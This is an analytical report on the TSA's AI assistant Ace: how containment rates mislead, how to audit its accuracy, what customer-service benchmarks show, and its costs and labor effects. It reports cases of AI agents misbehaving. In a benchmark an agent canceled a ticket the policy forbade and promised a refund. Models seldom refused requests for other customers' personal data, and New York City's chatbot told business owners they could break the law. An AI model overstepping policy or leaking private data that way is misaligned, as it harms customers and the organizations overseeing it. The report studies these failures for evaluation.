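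Ace can answer a question about a 200 ml bottle without knowing who is asking, but it would need more information to help a traveler whose request for checkpoint assistance has been lost. If most of the questions it gets are about packing, it is quite plausible that Ace handles 96% of them all without a person.

The third factor is how easily people can reach an employee. Southwest's agent can ask a customer to clarify a request at most twice before it escalates, and it immediately hands over any conversation involving safety or legal issues. Both rules are sensible, but they lower the containment rate. An agent that asked six times would escalate less often, partly because more customers would give up first.

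Staff hours have a similar effect. If a traveler needs a person after the staff have gone home, Ace could open a case for the next morning, and whoever sets up the statistics has to decide whether that counts as an escalation.

Salesforce had a related problem on its help site, where some customers open a chat only to reach a person, and it now counts those customers separately. Suppose that, of 100 customers, 10 ask for a person immediately, 20 reach one after the agent fails, and the agent resolves the remaining 70. The resolution rate is 70% of all customers, or 78% (70 of 90) if the company leaves out the 10 who asked for a person immediately. A company can honestly report either rate if it explains which one it is using.

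### What containment is good for

Containment has advantages. The software already records every handover, so the rate takes almost no work to calculate and is available the same day. It also tracks the work Ace passes to staff. If escalated conversations rose from 130 a day to 300, a manager would know that the team needed help long before anyone had graded a transcript. A sudden change could also point to a broken article or a new rule that travelers don't understand.

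Travelers also often stop writing because they got what they needed. Someone who asks whether a laptop has to come out of the bag, and gets a correct one-line answer, has little reason to write back. If the TSA counted everyone who left without replying as a failure, it would badly underestimate Ace. Raje's billing rules may do this in some cases. If a "turn" means a question together with its reply, a customer who gets a perfect answer on the first try has had only one turn, and the session doesn't count as a resolution.

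The TSA could raise Ace's containment rate by improving its articles or by hiding the option to reach a person, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean better service. In CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent*, customer service consultant Bill Staikos approved of charging for completed work but asked who defines "resolved" when a customer gives up, reopens the issue, escalates later or leaves unhappy. In *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing*, analysts at Constellation Research wrote that they expect "haggling over definitions and fuzzy math".

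Satisfaction scores might show whether conversations that never reach a person end well, but much of the reported evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. HR Dive reported that Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, told investors that customer satisfaction had stayed steady while AI agents handled 1.5 million inquiries on the help site in nine months. That is mildly encouraging, but customers who skip the survey have no score, and those who give up may be especially likely to skip it.

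Salesforce's *New Research* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,075 customer service professionals. Those whose organizations had deployed AI agents most often named customer satisfaction as the measure that had improved most. The survey didn't include their customers.

Salesforce also credits Southwest's agent with raising customer satisfaction "by 900%". The largest possible increase on a scale from 1 to 5 is 400%, so the figure must be based on some other kind of score, probably one that started very low. It is hard to interpret without the starting value.

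None of these figures measures whether individual customers had to ask again. That may be the most useful thing to find out about Ace, because repeat contacts affect both travelers and the TSA's workload.

### An audit that would settle it

If Ace runs on Agentforce, the TSA probably already has most of the material it needs for a proper check. Salesforce's *Investigate Agent Sessions and Intents* describes a table that lists each session's start time, outcome and quality score. A reviewer can open or download a session's transcript and follow a trace of the agent's steps, including what it retrieved from the knowledge base.

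Salesforce gives an example that is much like the medicine question. A customer of the fictional resort asks whether its cancellation policy has a medical exception, and the agent keeps repeating the general policy. The trace shows that the agent never searched for an exception. The customer asks for a person, so the failure shows up in the escalation rate. If the customer had given up instead, a reviewer would have had to read the transcript to find it.

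After the resort's manager fixes the articles, he reads 15 recent conversations to see whether the answers have improved. That is a reasonable quick check, but 15 conversations are too few to give a reliable percentage. Even if all 15 answers were correct, the agent could have an error rate of 18%, because at that rate about one in twenty samples of 15 would contain no errors.

An auditor would start with a random sample of all of Ace's conversations in a given month, including the escalated and abandoned ones. Sampling only conversations with low quality scores would make Ace look worse than it is, and sampling only those labeled resolved would make it look better. Salesforce notes that its session table leaves out sessions created by email in real time, so if Ace answers email, the auditor would need another source for those. The auditor should also repeat the exercise in a quieter month,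 when the mix of questions may differ from the summer's.

Next, people who know the TSA's rules, such as experienced employees from the Contact Center and TSA Cares, would grade the answers. Two of them should grade each conversation separately, without seeing the software's score, and a third should settle disagreements. They should use the rules in force on the day of the conversation, since an answer that was correct in June might be wrong by September.

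The graders also need a policy for incomplete answers, such as when Ace tells the traveler that the 200 ml bottle may go in a carry-on but leaves out the instruction to declare it. The TSA could reasonably count such an answer as correct or incorrect, as long as it decides before the grading starts. It would be better still to publish two rates, one that accepts these answers and one that doesn't. Some transcripts can't be graded because the traveler never mentioned what was in the bottle, and the audit should report how many there are instead of dropping them.

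The TSA could also use the expert grades to check the software's quality scores. If the two agree closely, the TSA could rely on the software's scores to monitor Ace cheaply between audits.

To find repeat contacts, the auditor would check whether the same traveler asked about the same subject again within, say, seven days. Much of the data may already be in one place, the TSA's Customer Service Managers App. Matching contacts to a traveler requires a phone number, an email address or an account, so it would miss anyone who used Ace anonymously. Some repeat contacts don't mean that Ace failed the first time, as when a traveler books a second trip and has a new question.

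A short survey after the trip could fill part of that gap by asking whether Ace's answer matched what happened at the checkpoint. The TSA announced that its 2024 plan included an in-person survey of passengers at about 20 airport checkpoints in 2025, but that method would be very inefficient for Ace. There are only one or two Ace conversations for every thousand passengers, so a survey of 10,000 people at checkpoints would find perhaps 10 or 20 who had used it. Asking travelers at the end of a chat for permission to contact them later would work much better.

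The sample doesn't have to be enormous. For a random sample of n conversations in which a share p have a confirmed correct answer, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If the true verified resolution rate were 86.4%, as in the illustration, the margins would be:

| Conversations in the sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±6.7 percentage points |
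| 400 | ±3.4 percentage points |
| 1,000 | ±2.1 percentage points |
| 4,500 | ±1.0 percentage point |

A sample of 400 would be enough to distinguish 86.4% from 96%. These margins cover only sampling error, not graders' mistakes or conversations missing from the records.

A random sample gives less precise results for small groups. If 5% of conversations concern medical devices, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about 50 of them, and the margin of error for that group would be about ±9.5 points. A wrong answer about a medical device can also do more harm than one about toiletries. The auditor could sample a few hundred more of these conversations and give each one less weight in the overall rate, so that the group still counts for 5%.

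Adam Mansfield, whose firm UpperEdge sells companies help negotiating with Salesforce, advises buyers to settle such matters in the contract. He says they should insist on a clear definition of a resolution, reports that let them verify the count, and recourse if the reported rate doesn't match their experience. The advice would suit a government agency as well.

If two graders each spent five minutes on every transcript in a sample of 1,000, the grading would take only about 167 hours in total, or roughly a month of one person's time.

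## How often such agents give wrong answers

Neither Salesforce nor the TSA appears to have published an accuracy figure for Ace, and no outside test of it seems to be public.

Salesforce has given accuracy figures for its other agents, but they are hard to apply to Ace. Benioff said in an interview that the company's agents were about 93% accurate, according to Salesforce Ben, a trade site about Salesforce's products. If Ace were equally accurate and gave one answer per conversation, about 7,000 travelers a month would get a wrong answer, compared with about 4,000 whose conversations go to staff.

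Salesforce has given two different forecasts of how accurately Hallie, the agent at Heathrow, would write case summaries. One was 99.5% accuracy on airport and airline information, or one error in every 200 summaries. The other was 95%, or one error in every 20. Both figures are weak evidence of how accurate Hallie's answers to passengers are, because they are forecasts and the summaries in the second account are for employees.

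Better evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers give to many models in order to compare them.

### Benchmarks for customer service agents

Salesforce's own researchers built one of these tests, *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025). They filled two copies of the company's software with invented records, one for a firm that sells to businesses and one for a firm that sells to consumers. Agents then had to do 19 kinds of work, such as answering questions from knowledge articles or sending a case to the right employee. The test has 4,280 queries in total.

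For most tasks, a program checked whether the agent named exactly the right record or value. For answers written in sentences, it measured how many words they shared with a reference answer. Word overlap is a crude test for a service like Ace, because "you may bring the bottle" and "you may not bring the bottle" share nearly all their words.

The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed about 58% of the tasks when it received all the information in one message. When a simulated customer revealed the information gradually, the best result was about 35%. With everything in one message, Gemini scored 83% or more on routing cases and sales leads according to set rules, but only about 35% on searching and interpreting text, which is closer to what Ace does.

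These models are from early 2025, so their scores are out of date. The drop in scores from single messages to conversations is still a good reason to test Ace on whole conversations.

Huang and colleagues also asked for information that the agents should have refused to give, such as other customers' personal details. Without special instructions, no model refused more than 3% of the time. An explicit instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals only to about 24%. These results support protecting records with account permissions instead of instructions.

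The most widely used tests are the τ-bench (tau-bench) family. Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, released the first version in June 2024 and has expanded it since. In each task, a language model plays a customer with hidden instructions. The agent has a policy manual and tools for jobs such as searching flights, changing bookings and issuing refunds. When the conversation ends, a program compares the customer database with the correct version.

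OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many AI models, describes one of the airline tasks on its *τ²-Bench* page. A customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket, but the policy forbids it because the booking is more than 24 hours old and has no insurance. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini canceled the ticket anyway and promised a $208 refund, but in another it correctly refused.

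### Why researchers repeat the tests

A single run would have shown GPT-4o mini either passing or failing that task, depending on luck. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k separate tries. If p is the agent's chance of success at one task in one try, then:

pass^k = the average of pᵏ over all tasks

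Two agents that are each right 90% of the time can have different pass^8 scores, which measure how often an agent answers the same question correctly eight times in a row. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every question, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If it always gets the same nine questions out of ten right and the tenth wrong, its pass^8 is 90%.

If an agent's mistakes vary, a suspicious traveler could catch them by asking the same question again and comparing the replies. If the agent repeats the same mistake every time, asking again might make the traveler *more* confident in it. The TSA could fix a repeated mistake more easily, though, since an auditor could find the question that always fails and correct the article behind it.

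In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that even strong models such as GPT-4o succeeded at fewer than half of the tasks. They succeeded in all eight tries at a retail task less than 25% of the time.

Newer agents are more consistent. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test with 555 tasks, reports that one system's success rate fell from 85.53% to 78.20% when it had to complete a task in all three runs to pass. If every task had been equally difficult for it, the second figure would have been about 63%. Many of its failures were therefore on the same tasks, as with the second imaginary agent.

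Customer support was the hardest area in *CRM-Agent-Bench*. The 16 models averaged 56.35% on it, compared with 77.15% on travel, the next hardest. The model with the best customer support score, 68%, ranked twelfth overall, so a buyer who picked an agent's language model by overall rank could easily miss it.

### The newest scores

On November 20, 2026, GPT-5.1 had the top score on OpenRouter's airline test, at 80.0%. Another 38 entries scored at least 75%, so the test no longer separates the better models well.

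Some of the remaining failures may come from flaws in the test. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, adapted τ-bench for Japanese and found that about 10% of its airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer has several payment cards and the instructions don't make clear which one to use, so even a perfect agent has to guess. On the six airline tasks that needed repair, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.8% before the repairs and 77.8% in the repaired Japanese version.

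Yano and colleagues also found a scoring error that raised weak models' scores. The original program retried empty or garbled replies, then dropped the trial if the problem persisted. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93.3% even though it gave empty replies in half of its airline trials. Its score fell to 28.7% when Yano and colleagues counted empty and garbled replies as failures. Ace's 96% could be inflated in a similar but milder way if it covers only routine questions.

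Claude Fable 5 scored 90.7% on airline tasks, 84.5% on retail tasks and 99.4% on telephone support tasks in the repaired Japanese test, so good agents now do most of this work correctly.

The benchmark that looks most like Ace's job is harder than the ordinary airline test, which gives the agent the policy manual at the start. In *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the agent instead had to search 698 documents from an invented bank to find the rules and even some of its tools. *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out that most real agents work under similar conditions, because an organization's internal knowledge was not in the model's training data.

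The test has 97 tasks. In March 2026, the best agent completed 25.52% of them on a single try, and no agent completed more than 13 tasks (13.40%) on all four tries. By early December, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page, which tracks newer models on these banking tasks, was 51.3%.

| Test | Top score | Model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks in Japanese (Yano and colleagues) | 90.7% | Claude Fable 5 | October 2026 |
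| Airline tasks (OpenRouter) | 80.0% | GPT-5.1 | November 2026 |
| Customer support (*CRM-Agent-Bench*) | 68.0% | Muse Glimmer 30B | October 2026 |
| Banking tasks with a document library (Artificial Analysis) | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max | December 2026 |

Ace is probably wrong less than half the time. The banking tasks require an average of 18.6 documents and about ten actions, and one wrong action can spoil the whole task. An agent with a 93.5% chance of getting each of ten steps right would complete only 51% of the tasks (0.935¹⁰). By contrast, the question about a 200 ml bottle of medicine needs one search and perhaps two passages. The TSA's rules are also public, so the model has probably seen many of them before, though some of what it saw will be out of date.

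Another limitation of the benchmarks has the opposite effect, because it can hide wrong answers. They mostly grade the changes an agent makes to a database, whereas Ace mainly answers questions. In an example from OpenRouter, an agent correctly downgraded five reservations but then told the customer the savings were $14,965 instead of $23,553. The grading program caught the error only because the task included a check for that number. In other tasks, it would pass an agent that changed nothing and gave a useless reply.

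*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists typical customer service failures as giving incorrect information, violating policies, failing to complete transactions and misunderstanding what the customer wants. An agent that mainly answers questions handles few transactions, but it can still misinform or misunderstand travelers.

### Government chatbots

Experience with government chatbots is closer to Ace's situation, but there is less measurement.

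The UK's Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat to answer questions using the government's main website, GOV.UK. It invited about 1,000 people to a pilot and reported the results in January 2024. Nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, but the team concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK. It found a few cases of invented information, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions, and thought that better searching and clearer questions would help.

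Some users also dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Travelers could easily do the same with a chatbot that carries the TSA's name, and people who trust a source are less likely to check it. The UK government continued the project, opening a larger trial to as many as 15,000 business users in November 2024 and later planning to put the chatbot in its mobile app.

New York City's chatbot for business owners did worse. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, a news site that covers technology, found that it was telling people they could do illegal things, such as taking a share of their workers' tips or refusing cash at their shops. When ten members of The Markup's staff asked it whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers, all ten got the same wrong answer, so asking again would not have helped.

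The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down to save money. The Markup's tests found serious errors, but its reporters chose the questions, so the results don't measure the error rate in ordinary use.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has an older tool, the Interactive Tax Assistant, that gives an answer after users respond to a series of set questions. Law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky studied it and similar tools for a federal advisory body in 2022. They found that automated guidance sometimes simplifies the law so much that the answer departs from it. Fixed wording doesn't prevent this, because a person can write an oversimplified answer in advance. The IRS also introduced chatbots and telephone voicebots in 2022, but the study was a legal review and did not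 measure how often those bots were wrong.

### Why airport questions go wrong

Trailhead, Salesforce's training site, advises builders to find the cause of a wrong answer before trying to fix it: the system's design, its data or the way people use it. Airport security has examples of all three.

One reason such agents can give wrong answers is that rules change. In July 2025, after almost 20 years, the TSA stopped requiring most passengers to take off their shoes. Much of the writing about airport security still describes the old rule, and if an old article remains in the knowledge base, the agent may repeat it. The possible change to the liquids rule would be harder to handle, because it might apply only to some PreCheck members. An article that reported the end of the limit without that condition would mislead everyone else.

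The obvious remedy is to give the agent the right article, and Shi and colleagues' results indirectly support this. Their agents completed 17% to 19% of the banking tasks on average when they had to search the library, and 32% when the researchers supplied exactly the right documents. When the entire library was put into the prompt, the best score was only about 12%. None of these experiments involved an outdated document, but they suggest that removing old articles would help more than adding new ones alongside them.

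Procedures also differ between airports and lanes, so "Do I need to take out my laptop?" has no single answer. A PreCheck member can normally leave a laptop in the bag, while someone in a standard lane may have to take it out, depending on the scanner. The agent fails when it assumes a lane instead of asking which one the traveler will use.

This kind of mistake is common in the benchmarks. Shi and colleagues attributed about 23% of their agents' failures to inefficient searching and unjustified assumptions. In one case, a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, and many agents assumed the question was about credit cards. Huang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not collected all the information it needed in nine of the 20 failed conversations they examined.

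The obvious remedy is to ask travelers more questions. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the models that asked more did tend to score higher, but this is weak evidence because better models may ask more questions and also be better at everything else. When a traveler's question has two possible answers, the agent could sometimes give both in two sentences, so the traveler wouldn't have to reply.

Answers about medical exceptions go wrong for a different reason. The agent has to combine a general rule with a special one, and its search may find only the general rule. Even with both, the model can apply them wrongly. In Shi and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 24.74% with its best search method and 39.69% when given the right documents, so searching was only part of its difficulty. They attributed about 14.5% of failures across all the agents to products and policies that depended on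 one another.

Some measurements suggest that better retrieval helps with medical questions, but it is unlikely to be enough. TSA staff could also write a single article for each common device, covering the rule, the exception and the steps at the checkpoint. The model would then have less to combine, though nobody seems to have measured how much this would improve the answers.

Ace also can't verify what travelers say about themselves, for example that they need a liquid for medical reasons. About 4% of the failures in the banking test came from agents that believed a customer without checking, such as one who falsely claimed that the bank had approved every dispute. Ace can reasonably accept a traveler's word, but it should make clear that the officer at the checkpoint will decide.

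Agents can fail at several steps when answering questions in a language other than English. Yano and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.1% in English and 85.4% in Japanese on the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, dropped from 82.9% to 52.8%. On the retail tasks, however, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better in Japanese. The simulated customers also followed their instructions less faithfully in Japanese, so the agents may not have caused all of the failures.

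The test itself caused some failures. In a version made mainly by machine translation, customers wrote their names in Japanese characters while the database still had them in English, so searches failed. Yano and colleagues replaced the names and places with Japanese ones and had experts review the translation. For one model, retail failures caused by the test then fell from 54 to 4, out of 342 trials.

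That result supports adapting the whole system to a language rather than translating only the text that users see. It is unclear which languages Ace accepts. If it answers in Spanish from English articles, the TSA should audit those answers separately.

Some questions rest on a false premise. Tom's Guide's *I kept hearing about a new TSA 'clear bag rule'* describes asking ChatGPT whether the TSA now requires clear carry-on bags, as rumored. ChatGPT correctly replied that it could find no official announcement, but the question was neutral. "What size of clear bag do I need?" is harder because it assumes the rule exists, and the agent has to reject that assumption before it can answer.

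The search may also return text that looks relevant but isn't, such as the size of the clear bag for liquids. If the model doesn't detect the mismatch, it could confirm the rumor and supply a measurement.

A little evidence suggests that models can handle missing information. Two of the 97 banking tasks check that the agent doesn't invent an answer when the library has none. Agents without access to the library scored about 2% on the full test, partly because they could pass those two tasks. But two tasks are far too few to show how Ace would respond to the many rumors about airport security. The TSA could collect the most common rumors and write an article to correct each.

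### What a wrong answer costs

Most of Ace's mistakes probably do little harm. A traveler who hears that shoes still have to come off might wear slip-ons for no reason. One who hears that a large bottle of shampoo is allowed in a carry-on will have to throw it away or go back and check the bag.

An outdated answer makes travelers more careful than they need to be if the rule has since become looser, but it can leave them stuck at the checkpoint if the rule has become stricter. For example, in May 2025 the TSA began enforcing the REAL ID law, under which an ordinary state driver's license is no longer enough for a domestic flight. In February 2026 it introduced a $45 identity check, which may not succeed, for people who arrive without an acceptable document. A traveler who learns from an old article that any license will do could have to pay the $45 or could miss the flight.

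Wrong answers about medicine or medical devices can have worse consequences than a missed flight. If an agent wrongly tells a traveler to pack liquid medicine in checked baggage and the airline loses the bag, the traveler may land without it. Some manufacturers also warn that X-rays can damage their insulin pumps or glucose sensors, so bad advice about screening could affect a device a traveler depends on.

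These questions are probably a small enough share of the total that the TSA could give them special treatment. If 2% of Ace's conversations concerned medical devices or missing identity documents, sending all of them to staff would add at most 2,000 conversations a month, or about 67 a day, to the existing 4,000 a month. Ace's containment rate would fall from 96% to no less than 94%. The real share could be different, but the TSA can calculate it from its own records.

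A human employee would not answer all of them correctly either.

### How accurate people are

The best comparison comes from another federal helpline. In 2004, staff at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called 1-800-MEDICARE 420 times. They asked six questions whose answers they already knew. The helpline's employees answered accurately in 61% of the calls and inaccurately in 29%. In 10%, the callers got no answer.

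The employees worked from prepared scripts, and the auditors found that many errors happened when employees didn't find the right script or didn't use it properly. An AI agent can make very similar errors by retrieving the wrong article or misreading the right one.

The same office made 300 calls to centers that answer doctors' questions about Medicare billing, and rated only 4% of the answers correct and complete. The billing questions were harder than the general ones, and the grading was stricter. An accuracy figure for people, like one for AI agents, means little unless you know what the callers asked and how the auditors graded the answers.

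These results are more than 20 years old and concern a different subject, so they don't show how accurate the TSA's employees are. The TSA does not appear to have published an accuracy rate for the Contact Center or AskTSA. Its employees may well do better on a simple question about liquids than Medicare's employees did on questions about insurance. They can also hear that a caller is confused, or ask a colleague.

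The TSA could easily test whether Ace gives wrong answers more often than Contact Center employees do. It could take a few hundred real questions from Ace's records, have callers ask the Contact Center the same questions, and mix the employees' answers with Ace's before giving them to graders.

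## What the agent saves, and what happens to the work

When Ace launched, 商傳媒 reported a forecast that it would cut the cost of an interaction with a traveler by more than 90% and save the TSA about $11 million in labor over three years. The outlet doesn't say who calculated these figures or how, and no fuller version of the forecast appears to be public.

### Two ways to reach $11 million

At its reported pace, Ace would have 3.6 million conversations in three years, so $11 million in savings is about $3.06 per conversation. If that is 90% of the old cost, a conversation used to cost about $3.40 and now costs about 34 cents.

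An old cost of $3.40 is on the low side but not absurd. Socitm, an association for people who run technology in British local government, estimated in 2012 that councils spent £2.83 (about $4.50 at the time) on a telephone contact and 15 pence on a web visit. In 2019 the research firm Gartner put the average cost per contact at $8.01 for live channels and about 10 cents for self-service. Self-service is more than 90% cheaper in both estimates, so a 90% cut is an ordinary claim for any tool that replaces a call, including a good web page.

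The TSA's calls appear to cost much more than $3.40 each. According to HigherGov, a database of government contracts, a Kentucky company called KECH runs the TSA Contact Center under a contract worth up to $53.1 million over five years from April 2023, or at most $10.6 million a year. TSA's *TCC Fiscal Year Report* lists 498,911 "agent-assisted" contacts in fiscal 2022, where "agent" means a person. At the contract's maximum value, that is about $21 per contact. At the higher pace of two quarters in fiscal 2023, about 561,000 contacts a year, it is about $19.

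The $20 figure is therefore a fair rough estimate, though it overstates the cost of labor because the contract also covers automated services. The first of the two counts comes from the year before the contract started. The estimate also depends heavily on which contacts are counted. TSA (2025) reported that the Contact Center answered 2.2 million calls and emails in 2024, which would bring the cost down to about $4.80 each. That count probably includes many callers who heard a recording and never spoke to anyone.

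The forecast of $11 million in savings could mean that each of Ace's 3.6 million conversations replaces a human contact costing about $3. It could also mean that only 550,000 of the conversations, or 15%, replace a contact costing $20.

The second version is more believable in one respect, because it allows for the many travelers who would never have called. But it still requires Ace to take over about 183,000 contacts a year from staff. That is about four-fifths of the 226,910 requests for information that the Contact Center's staff handled in fiscal 2022, although some of the savings could come from AskTSA, which answered another three million inquiries in 2024.

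### What Ace might cost

The price of Ace could help show which version is right, but it doesn't seem to be public. SamSearch lists a Carahsoft order for AskTSA's text messaging, but nothing connects that order to Ace. Agencies often buy software through resellers like Carahsoft, so the cost of Ace may be part of a larger order under another name.

List prices are a poor substitute for actual costs. State of AI's *Salesforce AI Ecosystem* (2026), a secondary source that cites Salesforce's pricing page, gives $2 per conversation under the original pricing model and 10 cents per action under a later one.

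At 10 cents an action, the 34 cents in the first calculation would pay for three actions, which seems enough for most packing questions. At $2 a conversation, the cost of a $3.40 exchange would fall by only 41%, but the cost of a $20 call would fall by 90%. Each version of the forecast therefore matches a different one of Salesforce's prices.

Salesforce projects that Southwest Airlines' agent will save $6 million a year, "a seven-fold return on investment". If that means savings divided by cost, Southwest spends about $860,000 a year. The agent had 2 million interactions in roughly ten months, or 2.4 million a year, so each one costs about 36 cents. That is close to the 34 cents for Ace and suggests that a large customer can pay far less than $2. But the estimate relies on Salesforce's projection about its own product, so it is weak support for the forecast.

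### Labor saved is not money saved

To get from labor to money, the TSA would have to subtract what it spends on Ace and leave out the conversations that replaced nothing:

net saving = (conversations × share that replaced a human contact × labor cost of each contact) − cost of running Ace

The share could be well below 100%, because some travelers who ask Ace would otherwise have asked nobody. The table starts from the $11 million, or $3.06 of labor per conversation, and subtracts three years of fees at two possible prices.

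| Share of conversations that replaced a human contact | Labor saved | Left after fees of $0.30 a conversation | Left after fees of $2 a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $11.0 million | $9.9 million | $3.8 million |
| 50% | $5.5 million | $4.4 million | −$1.7 million |
| 25% | $2.8 million | $1.7 million | −$4.5 million |
| 10% | $1.1 million | about zero | −$6.1 million |

At $2 a conversation, Ace would need to replace a human contact about 65% of the time to break even if each contact costs about $3.10. If each costs $20, it would need to do so only 10% of the time. Whether Ace saves money therefore depends as much on the cost of a human contact as on the quality of the software, and the TSA could calculate that cost from its invoices.

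Besides the fees, the TSA has to pay people to set the agent up, correct its articles and read its transcripts. Forrester's *Total Economic Impact*, one of the studies that the research firm produces for software vendors, models a composite customer of Agentforce over three years. In the model, the customer gains $2.8 million in benefits and spends $564,000, including $134,000 of staff time for setup, training and management. If Ace had the same ratio of costs to benefits, it would cost about $2.2 million and the TSA would keep about $8.8 million. The comparison is rough because the agent in Forrester's model handles only 35% of cases without staff, a far smaller share than Ace reportedly handles alone.

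The Contact Center's contract has a fixed price, according to HigherGov. If that price covers the whole service, KECH benefits when fewer people call, and the TSA pays the same amount until it renegotiates. If the price varies with the number of calls, the TSA would save money sooner. The contract can run until April 2028, but a three-year forecast that starts in the summer of 2026 ends in 2029. Some of the $11 million may therefore depend on a contract that nobody has signed yet.

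### Who does the work now

Ace can't search bags or check identity documents, so it doesn't do the work of checkpoint officers, who are the focus of most public discussion of TSA jobs. The federal performance page *Transportation Security Administration* lists passenger screening and "Getting help from TSA" as separate services, and Ace belongs to the second. Better-prepared travelers might make officers' work easier, but they would still need screening.

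Most of the people who answer the Contact Center's calls work for KECH, not the government. HigherGov estimates that KECH's contract supports 58 full-time jobs. The total may be higher, because OrangeSlices AI, a site that tracks federal contracts, also lists a $5.1 million Contact Center award to Systems Integration.

A KECH job advertisement, *Work At Home Transportation Customer Service Representative* (2025), offers $20.23 an hour for a 40-hour week of answering questions from home by telephone and other channels. Applicants need a year of call center experience and a TSA clearance, and they must accept any shift between 7 am and 11 pm on any day of the week.

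Federal employees oversee the service. A TSA job notice describes a post in the Traveler Engagement Division that involves planning and managing contracts. AskTSA has its own team, and TSA (2020) introduced two of its leads and a branch manager. It said the leads take technical questions to subject matter experts elsewhere in the agency, but didn't give a headcount or say whether the people writing the replies were contractors.

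These details make the $11 million saving look large. It is $3.67 million a year, or 35% of the maximum yearly value of KECH's contract. A full-time worker on $20.23 an hour earns about $42,000 a year, so the saving equals the wages of 87 people, more than the 58 HigherGov estimates the contract employs. The forecaster must have included more than wages at that rate. Including overhead, technology and profit, the contract costs about $183,000 a year per job, and at that rate the saving equals about 20 jobs. The forecast may also include AskTSA's staff, or people the TSA expected to hire as passenger numbers grew.

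There seems to be no public announcement of job cuts or transfers because of Ace. In November 2025, KECH was still recruiting people to start the following February, a few months before Ace went into service. That hiring could reflect rising demand, but call centers also hire constantly to replace people who leave, so it is weak evidence of what KECH has done since.

### What happened at other employers

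In the best-known study of AI in customer support, the software helped staff answer customers instead of answering them itself, as Ace does. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, examined 5,172 support workers at a business software company. An AI assistant suggested replies during chats, which the workers could use or ignore.

Because different workers got the assistant at different times, the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained about 30%, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. With the assistant, workers with two months' experience performed about as well as workers with six months' experience who didn't have it.

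A 15% rise in output means the same work takes about 13% less time, far below the 90% in the forecast for Ace. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports a larger gain from giving tools to human advisers. Issuing a discount code used to take an adviser about 15 screens and 10 minutes, and now the adviser types a prompt. Much of that improvement presumably comes from replacing a cumbersome process, and a TSA representative doesn't go through 15 screens to look up the liquids rule.

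Salesforce went much further with its own support staff, which Benioff said in 2025 it had cut from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling so many of the cases. The company said it had moved hundreds of them to other work, such as sales and professional services, which leaves most of the 4,000 unaccounted for.

Benioff also says AI customer service saves his company $100 million a year, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Customer Service Is Saving a Major Tech Company $100 Million Annually*. That is $25,000 for each of the 4,000 jobs removed, less than a year's pay at KECH. Perhaps many of the jobs were in countries with lower wages, or the $100 million is what remains after other costs. Either way, the number of jobs removed is not a reliable measure of the money saved.

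The payments company Klarna is the usual example of a firm that regretted such cuts. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna had decided that it still needed some human agents, and it began recruiting again so that customers could always reach one. But it kept the assistant, and by late 2025 it said the software was doing the work of 853 people.

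Figures for whole occupations are less clear. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of customer service representatives, about 2.8 million in 2024, will fall 5% by 2034. In 2025, Brynjolfsson and two other colleagues used payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, including customer service. They found that employment had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Neither figure measures call-center employment in 2026, when 66% of customer service organizations in a Salesforce survey used AI agents, up from 39% in 2025.

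If the damage does mainly affect beginners, it would eventually affect employers like KECH, which wants new staff to have a year's experience from somewhere else.

### The Labor Department's agent

The closest federal comparison is the Department of Labor Agent (DOLA), which also runs on Salesforce software. Nextgov's *VHA, Labor Department tap Salesforce for critical modernization efforts* described it in March 2026, when the department had not yet launched it. The department's National Contact Center covers 28 programs and receives 2.8 million inquiries a year, more than twice Ace's reported pace.

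DOLA will appear in a corner of the contact center's website, where it is designed to answer questions, recommend next steps, open formal cases and pass people on to staff. Having it open cases can save employees some typing, but it can also create work, because someone has to deal with each case, and more people may open one if it becomes easy to do so late at night.

Tanya Slater Lowe, who directs the contact center, defined success as "great customer experience" and didn't give a savings target. That goal would be harder to meet than containment, but it doesn't require the department to cut $11 million from a contract.

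### Easier questions gone, harder ones left

Salesforce usually argues that an agent handles routine questions and gives staff more time for the rest. Salesforce (2026) makes this argument about Engine, a travel company where average support time fell by 15%. Southwest wants to move half of its yearly contacts to its agent so that employees can spend more time with travelers who need them.

The TSA has plenty of work like this. Contact Center staff handled 45,575 requests for assistance in fiscal 2022, more than double the year before, and the largest named category was help for travelers with autism. If Ace answers the repeated questions about the liquids rule, representatives could spend longer arranging help for these travelers.

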